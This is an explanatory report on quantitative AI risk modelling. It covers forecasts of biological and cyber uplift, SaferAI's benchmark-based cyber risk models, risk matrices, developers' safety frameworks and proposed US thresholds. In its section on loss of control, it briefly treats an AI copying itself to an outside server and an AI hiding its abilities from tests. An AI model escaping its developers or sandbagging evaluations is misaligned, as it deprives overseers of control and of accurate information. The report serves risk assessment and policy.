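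The forecasters did less well at predicting AI. The experts and superforecasters expected the capabilities in the survey to arrive in 2030 or later. By the time the study appeared, tests by the institute and SecureBio indicated that language models had reached some of them.

Forecasters made the opposite mistake about practical laboratory work, overestimating how much language models would help novices. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compares the forecasts with the results of the trial by Hong and colleagues. The forecasters expected 27% of novices to succeed with language models and 12% without them, but about 5% succeeded with them and 7% without. Superforecasters came closer than the experts in biosecurity and virology. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk in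 2028.

Forecasters had thus underestimated how well AI would do on tests and overestimated how much it would help people in a laboratory. A developer that used the troubleshooting test as its trigger might already apply the experts' 1.5%, while one that used the laboratory trial might stay near 0.3%, because the models of mid-2025 produced no clear gain in that trial. The accuracy of the risk estimate therefore depends on the choice of test, and the trial is the better choice because it is closer to what an attacker would have to do.

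One later forecast agrees well with Righetti's calculation. The forecasters would expect human-caused outbreaks to become twice as likely if a future trial found that language models made novices five times as likely to succeed. In Righetti's calculation, an epidemic becomes about 1.8 times as likely if STEM graduates' success rate rises fivefold and nothing else changes. That increase is smaller than fivefold because most of today's risk comes from biologists, whose success rate stays the same.

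### Can anybody estimate this?

Critics can object that there are hardly any past cases to learn from. No terrorist has ever caused an epidemic with an infectious virus, and experience will correct the estimates very slowly. Ten years without an attack would be 90% likely if the yearly probability were 1% and 98.5% likely if it were 0.15%, so such a decade would barely help to distinguish Righetti's two scenarios.

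The few records that exist may also be incomplete. At Righetti's central rate, 20 million STEM graduates would make about 18 attempts in 30 years, most of them unsuccessful, but only about two are known. He thinks public databases miss many attempts. For example, they show about one ricin case every three years in the United States this century, but some experts told him that more than ten people a year intend to use the poison. If the record for viruses is nearly complete, however, his rate is several times too high.

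Most of the inputs are also subjective. Righetti chose how much weight to give each comparison, and he set aside survey answers that looked implausible to him. Someone who made different judgments could get a very different answer from the same formula. Righetti notes that this has happened with nuclear terrorism, where Matthew Bunn and John Mueller used similar models and reached sharply different conclusions.

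Multiplying several guesses can itself introduce bias. People able and determined enough to succeed in the laboratory are probably also better than average at avoiding the police, so an analyst who multiplies the two low probabilities as if they were independent will underestimate the risk. Righetti warned his reviewers about this and raised his own estimates to allow for it, but one reviewer said they did not know how to separate the two kinds of success.

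The resulting ranges are extremely wide. With the new AI, Righetti's yearly probability runs from 0.15% to 13%, so a regulator with a limit of 1% could use the same analysis to justify approving the AI or banning it. Reviewers' uncertainty also grew with each step of the calculation. Their ranges spanned a factor of about ten for the number of capable people, 100 for the probability of an epidemic and 1,000 for deaths.

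The relative increase is less uncertain than the totals. The chance that an attack becomes an epidemic and the number of deaths are the same with and without the new AI, so they cancel out when Righetti compares the two cases. Someone who thinks he has exaggerated the danger of known viruses tenfold can still accept that AI would make an epidemic seven times as likely. A developer with a relative limit, such as a rule against more than doubling the risk, could therefore use the calculation with more confidence than one with an absolute limit. The developer would still need to know who the likely attackers are and whether AI would encourage more of them to try.

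Righetti accepts that no analysis can remove the uncertainty. But he argues that a developer must make further assumptions to decide from test results whether to act, and how strongly, and that a simple calculation lets other people see and dispute those assumptions. So a developer that restricts models at a 10-point gain but not at a three-point gain has already guessed how many people would misuse them, even if it has not written the guess down.

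This is a good answer to the charge of subjectivity, but a weaker one to the worry that readers will remember "14,000 deaths" and forget the range. Righetti reduces that danger by publishing his ranges and an interactive version of the calculation. A critic who thinks 0.03 attempts per million is too high can change it and see how the result changes. They couldn't do this with a threshold of "meaningful help" because it contains no number.

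## Estimating likelihood and severity in cyber and other risks

Cybercrime should be easier to estimate than bioterrorism, because criminals attack companies every day and some attacks leave records. Researchers at SaferAI, a research organisation, have combined such records with expert judgement to estimate how much AI adds to the damage. They start from benchmarks, standard sets of tasks that developers already run on their models, so they don't need a trial like Righetti's for each new model. However, someone still has to judge what a benchmark score means for a real attack.

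### From a benchmark score to a probability

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried this for one stage of one attack. In their scenario, a criminal group tricks staff at a large American company into giving it access, installs malware on the company's systems, and then steals data or money. The experts estimated only how likely the group was to develop and deploy the malware successfully, assuming the group already had access and could get around the AI's safeguards. Professional forecasters in another study had put that chance at 25% without AI.

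The benchmark was Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions. The fastest human team's time on each puzzle gives a rough measure of its difficulty. The researchers chose five puzzles and, for each one, asked the experts to suppose that it was the hardest the AI could solve. The experts worked in two groups and had 15 minutes per puzzle to write down an estimate, discuss it and revise it.

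Seven of the 20 invited experts took part to the end, and the researchers excluded the answers of two who had misunderstood the question. The table shows the average of the final estimates from the other five experts, three in Group A and two in Group B.

| Fastest human time on the hardest puzzle the AI can solve | Chance of success, Group A | Chance of success, Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 26% |
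| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% |

Murray and colleagues concluded that the AI of the time raised the chance from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that AI able to solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to between 40% and 65%. Group A thought that an AI that solves hard technical problems would help criminals a great deal, because many of them have limited skills. Group B replied, in effect, that real malware involves many connected problems, unlike the single isolated problem in a competition puzzle.

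If nothing else about the attack changes, an AI that solves the hardest puzzle would nearly triple the risk under Group A's estimate and increase it by about 50% under Group B's. A developer with a rule against more than doubling the risk would reject the AI under Group A's estimate but accept it under Group B's. A higher benchmark score could not resolve this disagreement, because both groups assumed the same score.

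The agreement within each group is also weaker evidence than it looks. On the four-hour puzzle, one member of Group A first estimated 40%, then moved to 55% after talking to colleagues who had written 55% and 60%. If all the experts had talked together, they might have settled on one figure and hidden the disagreement. Some also felt inclined to raise their estimate each time because they saw the puzzles in order of difficulty.

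### From one stage to a whole attack

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* extends the approach to whole attacks, in six steps.

1. Choose scenarios. The researchers combine types of attacker, target and method. In cybersecurity this produces 560 combinations, from which they keep a small number that are common or that AI might newly make possible.
2. Split each scenario into parameters. These are the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each stage, and the damage from a successful attack. The researchers leave out any stage that an attacker could skip.
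3. Set a baseline without AI. They estimate each parameter from past incidents and ask an expert to check the result. To test the checking, they falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one reviewer, and he objected to all three.
4. Link benchmarks to parameters. Each parameter gets the benchmark whose tasks most resemble the work involved. The best AI must still fail many of those tasks, or the benchmark could not register further progress.
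5. Elicit estimates. Experts judge what each parameter would be if the AI could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. They give a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies in between. Then they discuss their answers and revise them.
6. Combine the estimates by simulation. The researchers use a Monte Carlo simulation like Righetti's, except that each run draws all its values from the ranges of one expert, picked at random. The results form a range for the yearly damage.

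This invented example uses single values to keep the arithmetic simple. A ransomware attempt, in which criminals try to lock a victim's files and demand payment, must succeed at three stages. Without AI, the chances of success at each stage are 50%, 40% and 50%, so 10% of attempts succeed (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5). With AI, each chance rises by 10 percentage points, and 18% of attempts succeed (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6).

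| Parameter | Without AI | With AI | Multiplied by | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 60 | 1.2 | 17% |
| Attempts per group a year | 20 | 25 | 1.25 | 20% |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 10% | 18% | 1.8 | 54% |
| Damage per successful attack | $200,000 | $220,000 | 1.1 | 9% |
| Damage a year | $20 million | $59 million | 2.97 | 100% |

The damage almost triples, although no parameter doubles. A benchmark of hacking skill is mainly relevant to the third row, and a developer that looked only at that row would expect the damage to rise by 80%. The last column uses logarithms to divide up the increase, because the effects multiply. For example, the share for the number of groups is ln 1.2 / ln 2.97, or 17%. Defenders can use these shares to decide where to concentrate, and in this case they would gain most by making attempts fail.

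### Nine cyber risk models

SaferAI has applied the method to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They used Cybench and a second benchmark, BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws that companies had paid rewards for finding.

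Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small businesses. With ten parameters and five levels of difficulty, each expert had to make 50 estimates in each of two rounds, which took weeks or months. The researchers had approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. To cover all nine scenarios, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five fictional security specialists. One human expert then checked its answers for implausible values.

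In the small-business scenario, the language model's estimates of the chance of success at each stage were on average within 6% of the human experts' estimates. But its estimates of the number of attackers, their attempts and the damage were often lower, by up to 70%. The total multiplies these three quantities, so if all three were 70% lower, it would be about 97% lower (0.3³ ≈ 0.03). The human experts expected a much larger increase in total risk, in some cases more than ten times as large as the model's estimate.

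The human experts also disagreed far more about these quantities than about the chances of success. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. This disagreement is a problem for a method built on benchmarks, because a hacking test provides no direct evidence about how many people would take up ransomware or how much they would demand.

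In seven of the nine scenarios, estimates from the language model Claude implied that the AI of October 2025 had raised expected damage, most of all for phishing by amateurs. They implied a fall in the other two, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. Claude predicted that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, which is possible. Murray and colleagues also attribute the fall to Claude's ranges, which were often narrower than the baseline's.

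A narrower range can lower the average even when the best guess goes up. For quantities such as the number of attempts, the researchers use a distribution whose mean is

(lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6.

Suppose the baseline for yearly attempted attacks has a lowest value of 2, a best guess of 10 and a highest value of 100, which gives a mean of about 24. If Claude then estimates 5, 12 and 20, its best guess is higher than the baseline's, but the mean drops to about 12. The simulation would then show AI halving the number of attempts.

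Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, and say they published them so that experts could find out where they disagree. The same caution should apply to the ranking of the scenarios. If the ranges shrank more in some scenarios than in others, the ranking partly reflects how Claude expresses uncertainty.

### Costs, bands and tiers

Google DeepMind estimates attackers' costs instead of probabilities. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) draws on more than 12,000 real incidents to assemble a "basket" of typical attacks. Experts estimated how much each stage of an attack adds to the attacker's total cost, which includes time and expertise. A stage that makes up at least 10% of the total counts as a bottleneck, and the researchers then consider how much AI could reduce its cost.

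Suppose an attack costs $100,000, including $60,000 to find a flaw in the target's software and $4,000 to write deceptive emails. An AI that wrote the emails for free would save the attacker 4%, while one that halved the cost of finding the flaw would save 30%. This analysis helps a defender choose what to protect without guessing a probability of success. But analysts would need to know how many more attacks criminals would launch at the lower cost to derive a risk from it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* adds that money, time and knowledge have no common unit.

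A third approach comes from the nuclear industry. In 1975, the US nuclear regulator's Reactor Safety Study broke catastrophic reactor accidents into smaller failures, gave each a probability and combined them. This works if engineers can list the ways a system might fail, which nobody can do for a general-purpose AI. The method in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) therefore begins with a systematic search for hazards. As Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, assessors go through the AI's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, the tools and access it has, and the parts of society it could affect. They trace paths forward from the AI to possible harms and backward from harms to the features that would enable them. They also consider what could happen because the AI is bad at something.

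The assessors then estimate likelihood by multiplying three probabilities: that the capability exists, that somebody misuses it if it exists, and that the misuse causes harm. With invented values of 50%, 10% and 1%, the result is 0.05%. They place this figure in a broad band rather than reporting it, then combine the band with a severity level in a matrix that has ten levels of risk. The search covers far more than nine scenarios, but it can produce more than anyone has time to study. SaferAI covered fewer scenarios so that experts could make credible estimates of each attack.

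The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Risk Tiers* (2025) addresses a different problem. Each developer classifies risk in its own way, so outsiders cannot compare companies or add up the risk from all of them. The initiative brought together experts from government, industry, universities and civil society to lay the groundwork for standard tiers, defined by how much harm a system could do and how likely that harm is. Shared tiers would let a regulator see that one company's "high" is another's "moderate". The initiative says a complete standard needs further work.

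Bands and tiers avoid the appearance of precision, but they can rank risks in the wrong order, as the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed for risk matrices in 2008. In the invented matrix below, a yearly probability from 0.1% to 1% counts as "unlikely" and one from 1% to 10% as "possible". Any event that kills between 100 and 1,000 people counts as "major".

| Invented risk | Yearly probability | Deaths | Place in the matrix | Expected deaths a year |
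|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9% | 900 | Unlikely, major | 8.1 |
| B | 1.1% | 110 | Possible, major | 1.2 |
| C | 0.11% | 110 | Unlikely, major | 0.12 |

The matrix ranks B above A, although A causes almost seven times as many expected deaths. It also puts A and C in the same cell, although A is 67 times as large. A company that followed this ranking would spend money on B first. Wider bands make such errors larger, and the bands in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* span orders of magnitude.

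Often nobody knows these probabilities to within a factor of ten, as supporters of bands can point out, but the width of the band adds to that uncertainty. Assessors who have an estimate can publish it, with its range, next to the band. Readers could then see that A lies at the top of its cell and C at the bottom.

### Checking the numbers

A clear advantage of quantitative estimates over words such as "significantly" is that events can show them to be wrong. If a risk model predicts that AI will multiply damage by ten and the yearly statistics do not change, the risk model needs correcting. One of SaferAI's cyber risk models implies, for example, that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, criminal groups will carry out many more attacks that both lock and steal a victim's data. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* says the increase should be large enough for security companies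 to notice.

A failed prediction would be hard to interpret. If AI triples the number of capable attacks while better defences stop two-thirds of them, the damage stays the same, and a correct estimate of what AI adds looks wrong. Records of attacks are also poor. Victims hide attacks to protect their reputations, criminals publicise only their successes, and published figures for the same damage can differ widely. Databases of software flaws typically do not record whether AI helped to find them.

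Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, add that the baseline is disappearing. As criminals come to use AI for everything, nobody will be able to observe how they would do without it. Researchers may then have to recruit participants and compare those with AI to those without it. SaferAI would like to publish predictions before such trials, because the results would test its estimates more cleanly than crime statistics can. The forecasts of laboratory success in the previous section failed a test of this kind, so the forecasters lowered their estimates of the risk.

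Benchmarks also become less useful as AIs improve. In May 2024, GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the Cybench tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20% in early 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved more than half later that year. Once an AI solves every task, the risk model's estimate will stay the same even if later AIs are more capable. Researchers can add harder tasks, but they must then ask the experts to start again. Participants in the 2026 workshop favoured tests built for particular scenarios, such as the simulated networks that Britain's AI Security Institute uses.

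Another common error, which Righetti warned his reviewers about, is to treat parameters as independent. In a hypothetical three-stage attack, half of the attackers are skilled and have an 80% chance of success at each stage, while the other half have a 20% chance. Multiplying the average chance of 50% across the three stages gives an overall success rate of 12.5%. But skilled attackers complete all three stages 51.2% of the time (0.8³) and unskilled ones 0.8% of the time (0.2³), so the true average is 26%.

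SaferAI tries to prevent this error by asking experts for the chance of success at each stage among attackers who have passed the previous one. In the example, the right answers would be 50%, 68% and 76%, because skilled attackers make up a growing share of those who remain. Experts may not make that adjustment correctly in their heads. The SaferAI models also leave out some links between parameters, such as the likelihood that more people will try an attack once it succeeds more often. According to Jackson and colleagues, most current risk models assume that their parameters are independent. The number of possible links between pairs of parameters rises from ten with five parameters to 45 with ten.

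Jackson and others have proposed a more elaborate Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability for each combination of causes. It includes defences as well as attackers' abilities, and is meant to estimate the chance that a threat crosses a limit set by a regulator or company. The network needs many estimates. An event with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024. A standard network also cannot contain loops, such as attackers adapting to defences that were built in response to attacks. In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on which structure suits which risk.

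### Using an uncertain estimate

Publishing a range is the usual answer to the charge of false precision, and it helps, but the range covers only the uncertainty that the experts were asked about. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* says that its ranges describe uncertainty about the average and probably understate the total uncertainty where rare, extreme events cause most of the damage. It recommends modelling those events separately. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts' mean was already above the range containing the middle half of the results, so a minority of extreme cases strongly influenced it.

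Sensitivity analysis shows which inputs contribute most to an estimate's uncertainty. If one input caused most of it, a single good study could make the estimate far more useful. SaferAI's results are discouraging because the number of attackers, how many attempts they make, how often they succeed and the damage they cause all contributed similarly. If each of these four factors might be three times too high or too low, the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 81 in either direction. Measuring one of them perfectly would still leave a factor of 27.

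As with Righetti's estimates, comparisons are less uncertain than totals. A defender deciding whether to fund blocking initial access or stopping attackers from moving through a network only needs to know which has the larger effect.

A risk threshold requires more, because it limits the total risk. Nine scenarios do not cover all cybercrime, so somebody has to judge what share of it each represents. Suppose a regulator allows AI to add $1 billion of damage a year. If small-business ransomware represents 10% of cybercrime, the limit for that scenario is $100 million, but if it represents 2%, the limit is $20 million. The $39 million that AI adds in the invented ransomware example would be within the first limit but over the second. A developer could therefore model the scenario very well and still not know whether its AI meets the criterion.

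A developer can deal with this by deciding beforehand how it will treat the range as well as the limit, for instance by requiring that 95% of the simulated results fall below the limit for the scenario. This would give the developer a reason to pay for better evidence, since a narrower range would make approval more likely. It would also need independent reviewers to check the ranges, because it could pass by understating its uncertainty.

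### Where the method works worst

Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they cannot stop it, has no baseline, so analysts must estimate every parameter from scratch. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* still considers the method applicable, because such an event has an actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm. This may hold for a narrow scenario, such as an AI copying itself to an outside server, because testers can run it in a controlled setting and measure how often each step succeeds.

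Analysts cannot be sure that tests reveal everything the AI can do, and this doubt affects every parameter at once. Suppose tests suggest a 0.01% yearly chance of a catastrophe. If there is a 5% chance that the AI is hiding its abilities, and the yearly chance of catastrophe would then be 1%, the overall chance is about 0.06% (0.95 × 0.01% + 0.05 × 1%). The possibility of hidden abilities accounts for more than four-fifths of that total, although no benchmark measures the 5%. The same problem arises in cybersecurity, but there analysts can also look at what criminals do with the AI.

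Harms to rights are difficult for almost the opposite reason. They can be frequent and easy to count, but their severity is hard to compare with that of other harms. If an employer's software wrongly rejects disabled applicants twice as often as others, an auditor can measure the rate from the records. There is no attacker and no chain of steps to break, and the probability of harm is close to 100%. But the auditor has no accepted way to say how many unfair rejections equal one death or $1 million. A total could also hide who bears the harm, since a small average loss may fall entirely on one group. SaferAI does not claim that its method works for bias.

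*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), a companion to the cyber study, accepts that precise numbers are not always feasible or appropriate. According to Jackson and colleagues, it proposes firm guarantees against events that are unacceptable in any circumstances and probabilities for other risks. The law already treats some rights violations as unacceptable in this way. The EU's AI Act bans certain AI systems outright, so a provider cannot defend one by showing that the expected harm is small.

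## Who should set the criteria, and whether developers explain theirs

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and to explain how it chose them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

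Companies may define their thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people will use the model. The text, as quoted in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, adds that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". Almost any kind of limit could fit that description, so the promise to explain thresholds demands more of companies. An explanation lets readers dispute a company's reasons instead of taking its threshold on trust.

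At the same summit, 27 countries and the EU said they intended to define such thresholds before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Four months after Paris, *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) still described the thresholds as largely defined by AI companies themselves. Four more companies have joined the original 16. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that Mistral AI and Zhipu AI were among those that had not.

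### Duties to publish a limit and duties to meet one

A law can require a developer to publish its own threshold and keep to it, or it can set a threshold that every developer has to meet. Lawmakers have so far mostly let frontier AI developers choose their own thresholds.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring a full risk criterion. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, signatories must set clear and measurable thresholds of acceptable risk for each "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. They must also explain how the thresholds guide their decisions and justify why this approach ensures safety.

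These thresholds usually take the form of risk tiers. Signatories define the tiers by what a model can do, and may add risk estimates or other measures. At least one tier must lie above the level the model has reached. Signatories must also estimate the probability and severity of harm. They may express the estimate as a number, a position in a risk matrix, or a word such as "moderate", so a company can follow the code without giving a numerical probability.

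The code also requires a safety margin to allow for uncertainty and for safeguards that fail. Suppose a developer will accept a model only if it less than doubles a novice's chance of making a weapon, and the developer's tests may understate the true multiple by a fifth. The developer should act when the measured multiple reaches 1.6, because the true one could be 2 (1.6 / 0.8). The code does not set the size of the margin or the level of acceptable risk. But signatories must send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, so a regulator can at least read and question the justification.

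California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers both their thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the models that only their own staff use. Stelling and colleagues report that the state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

Because the fine depends on what a company has promised, companies have a reason to promise little. A developer that promises to withdraw a model if its filter misses more than 1% of dangerous requests breaks that promise if it keeps the model available at a miss rate of 1.1%, while a developer that says only that it "may consider" withdrawal can hardly break its promise. The fine is also small. For a company with yearly revenue of $500 million, it amounts to 0.2% of that revenue.

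CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both focus on adopting and publishing safety frameworks, and it describes an emerging consensus around this approach. Publication lets outsiders compare companies and notice when one loosens its threshold, but a company can still choose a lax threshold from the start.

### Fifty casualties or $1 billion

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. This sets the severity part of a risk threshold but not the likelihood part, because it doesn't limit how likely such an event may become before a developer has to stop.

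Anthropic used the same figures in a draft federal bill that it circulated in Congress and Politico published on 16 October 2026. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control.

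This goes further than a duty to publish, because the government could stop a model regardless of what its developer had promised. But the word "imminent" could exclude some of the largest risks. In the hypothetical cases below, "casualties" means people killed or seriously injured.

| Invented model | Chance of the incident in the next year | Casualties | Expected casualties | More than 50? | Imminent? |
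|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 40 | 36 | No | Probably |
| B | 30% | 60 | 18 | Yes | Perhaps |
| C | 0.1% | 100,000 | 100 | Yes | Probably not |

The government might be able to block only Model B, which has the fewest expected casualties. Model A would harm too few people, and a judge might not regard a 0.1% yearly chance as imminent, however terrible the event. A limit of ten expected casualties a year would stop all three models, although someone would have to estimate the probabilities first.

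Under Anthropic's draft bill, outside evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other agency could suspend it. Developers could pay the evaluators, but the payment could not depend on the evaluation's result. The bill would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary.

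Baker Botts observes that no incident the leading developers have disclosed has caused deaths or damage on this scale. That is weak evidence about whether the trigger is in the right place, because the bill is meant to let the government act before a catastrophe.

Critics think the draft could leave the government weaker than it is now. In June 2026, the government used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, says the draft would arguably make it legally harder than it is today to keep a dangerous model off the market. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable", but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. That bill would authorize the government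 to halt deployment of dangerous models, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. By 20 October, Anthropic had said it would revise its draft, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

### How the frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI assessed the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave each framework a score from 0% (no mention) to 100% on each criterion. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others checked it for consistency.

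The median framework scored 18%. A company that copied the best provision from the 12 frameworks on each criterion would score 54%. The table compares some of the results with the safety framework grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026).

| Developer | Overall score, SaferAI study | Score for analysing and evaluating risk | Institute's grade for its framework |
|---|---|---|---|
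| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | C+ |
| G42 | 24% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | C |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | D |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% | Not graded |

Only Meta (22%), OpenAI (16%) and xAI (13%) scored above 10% for defining a risk tolerance. No company stated a limit that combined likelihood with severity. Several described severity alone. xAI, for example, referred to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion of damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. Google DeepMind declined to attach acceptance criteria to its thresholds for misaligned models, which it called exploratory.

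The companies did no better at explaining their choices. None documented a process for setting its risk tolerance, and nearly all scored zero for seeking outside guidance or public input and for justifying departures from industry norms.

Some of these low scores follow from the choice of criteria. Stelling and colleagues, who include Siméon Campos, took the criteria from an earlier paper by Campos and others. That paper adopts the standards position, so a developer that agrees with the Frontier Model Forum that nobody can yet estimate the probability of harm will lose marks for a deliberate choice. This doesn't excuse the missing explanations, because a company can describe how it chose a capability threshold without estimating any probability, and all 12 companies have joined the Seoul commitments, which include a promise to explain their thresholds.

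SaferAI also had a stake in one of the results, because it helped G42, a technology company based in Abu Dhabi, write the framework that came third. The study discloses this in a footnote. G42 may have benefited from the advice of people who knew the criteria, although its framework still scored below 10% on risk tolerance.

The scores measure what companies have put in writing, so a company with careful habits but a short framework would score badly. The researchers did not judge whether the thresholds were sensible, so a company could score well even if it set them far too high. The study also predates Anthropic's rewritten policy of February 2026 and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. The ceiling for analysing and evaluating risk is 39%, compared with 75% for governance, where companies can borrow from other industries. This suggests that part of the problem is a lack of good methods.

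The Future of Life Institute compared the 2025 frameworks separately and reached a similar conclusion about explanations. Anthropic wrote that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" for some dangers, and shared its list of worrying capabilities only with selected organisations, such as Britain's AI Security Institute. OpenAI did not explain how it defined its levels. Google DeepMind referred to "ongoing analysis" without giving details, and Meta withheld the steps of its threat scenarios for security reasons.

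A company can reasonably keep secret a list of the steps towards a biological weapon, but it has less reason to withhold how much additional risk it will accept, since that figure would be of little use to an attacker. It could also give the sensitive parts of its reasoning to a regulator and publish the rest.

A numerical threshold is hardly better than a vague one if the developer doesn't explain it. In its 2025 framework, xAI limited its models to answering fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to giving dishonest answers less than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. The institute found that xAI had not tied either figure to a threat scenario or to particular safeguards. Readers cannot tell why xAI set the limit for dishonesty at 50% rather than at some other rate.

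For the July 2026 index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+ overall, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute advised Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk, and advised OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make their thresholds measurable. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and companies get credit in the index for answering its survey, though not in the grades for their frameworks. It publishes only the average grades, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed.

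The two assessments differ in places. Meta finished just ahead of Google DeepMind in the SaferAI study, but Google DeepMind has the better grade in the index. Stelling and colleagues attribute such differences to their own focus on explicit commitments. They marked Google DeepMind down for phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

### Did nine of 12 companies move their thresholds?

According to a caption in *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*, a September 2026 opinion piece in The Business Times, nine of the 12 leading AI companies had set thresholds "only to move the goalposts as competitive pressures mounted". The caption names neither the companies nor a source.

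The closest match is a finding in the July index. Its reviewers said that four companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models approached danger thresholds. Axios reported that the reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". The index covers nine companies, and 12 companies had published frameworks, so somebody may have combined the two numbers, but this is only a guess.

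Stelling and colleagues also report that a draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final version in August 2025. A month earlier, it had released Grok 4, whose cybersecurity abilities exceeded the thresholds in the draft. The evidence therefore supports a claim about five companies, and the figure of nine remains unverified.

Even for the five, a changed threshold is not necessarily worse. Developers learn which tests work, and Anthropic's difficulty in defining automated research is a fair example. Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot easily tell such improvements from weakened thresholds unless companies publish a record of each change and the reason for it.

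### What experts think

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the views of 166 experts, out of 379 invited, who took part in the autumn of 2024. Most of those invited belonged to a network of AI experts run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The others were AI researchers at leading institutions. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The table shows the average ratings for five ways of setting thresholds.

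| Who should set thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, researchers, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Companies alone | −1.43 |

The experts' main worry about companies was self-interest. The statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set averaged 1.54, the second-highest rating of all 98 statements. They also thought that companies might play down risks to stay within a limit (1.44) and that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56).

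Participants agreed much less about how to choose the limit, so a panel of these experts would first have to agree on a method. Expert opinion, limits from other industries and cost-benefit analysis each averaged about 0.6 as a basis for risk thresholds, while the risks people accept in everyday life averaged −0.02. Participants were evenly balanced on whether a company should be barred from releasing any model above a risk threshold, with an average of exactly zero.

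Private-sector workers were neutral about deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds (−0.08), while the others mildly favoured it (0.70). The private-sector group was also less supportive of companies notifying an independent public body after crossing a capability threshold (0.50 against 1.33).

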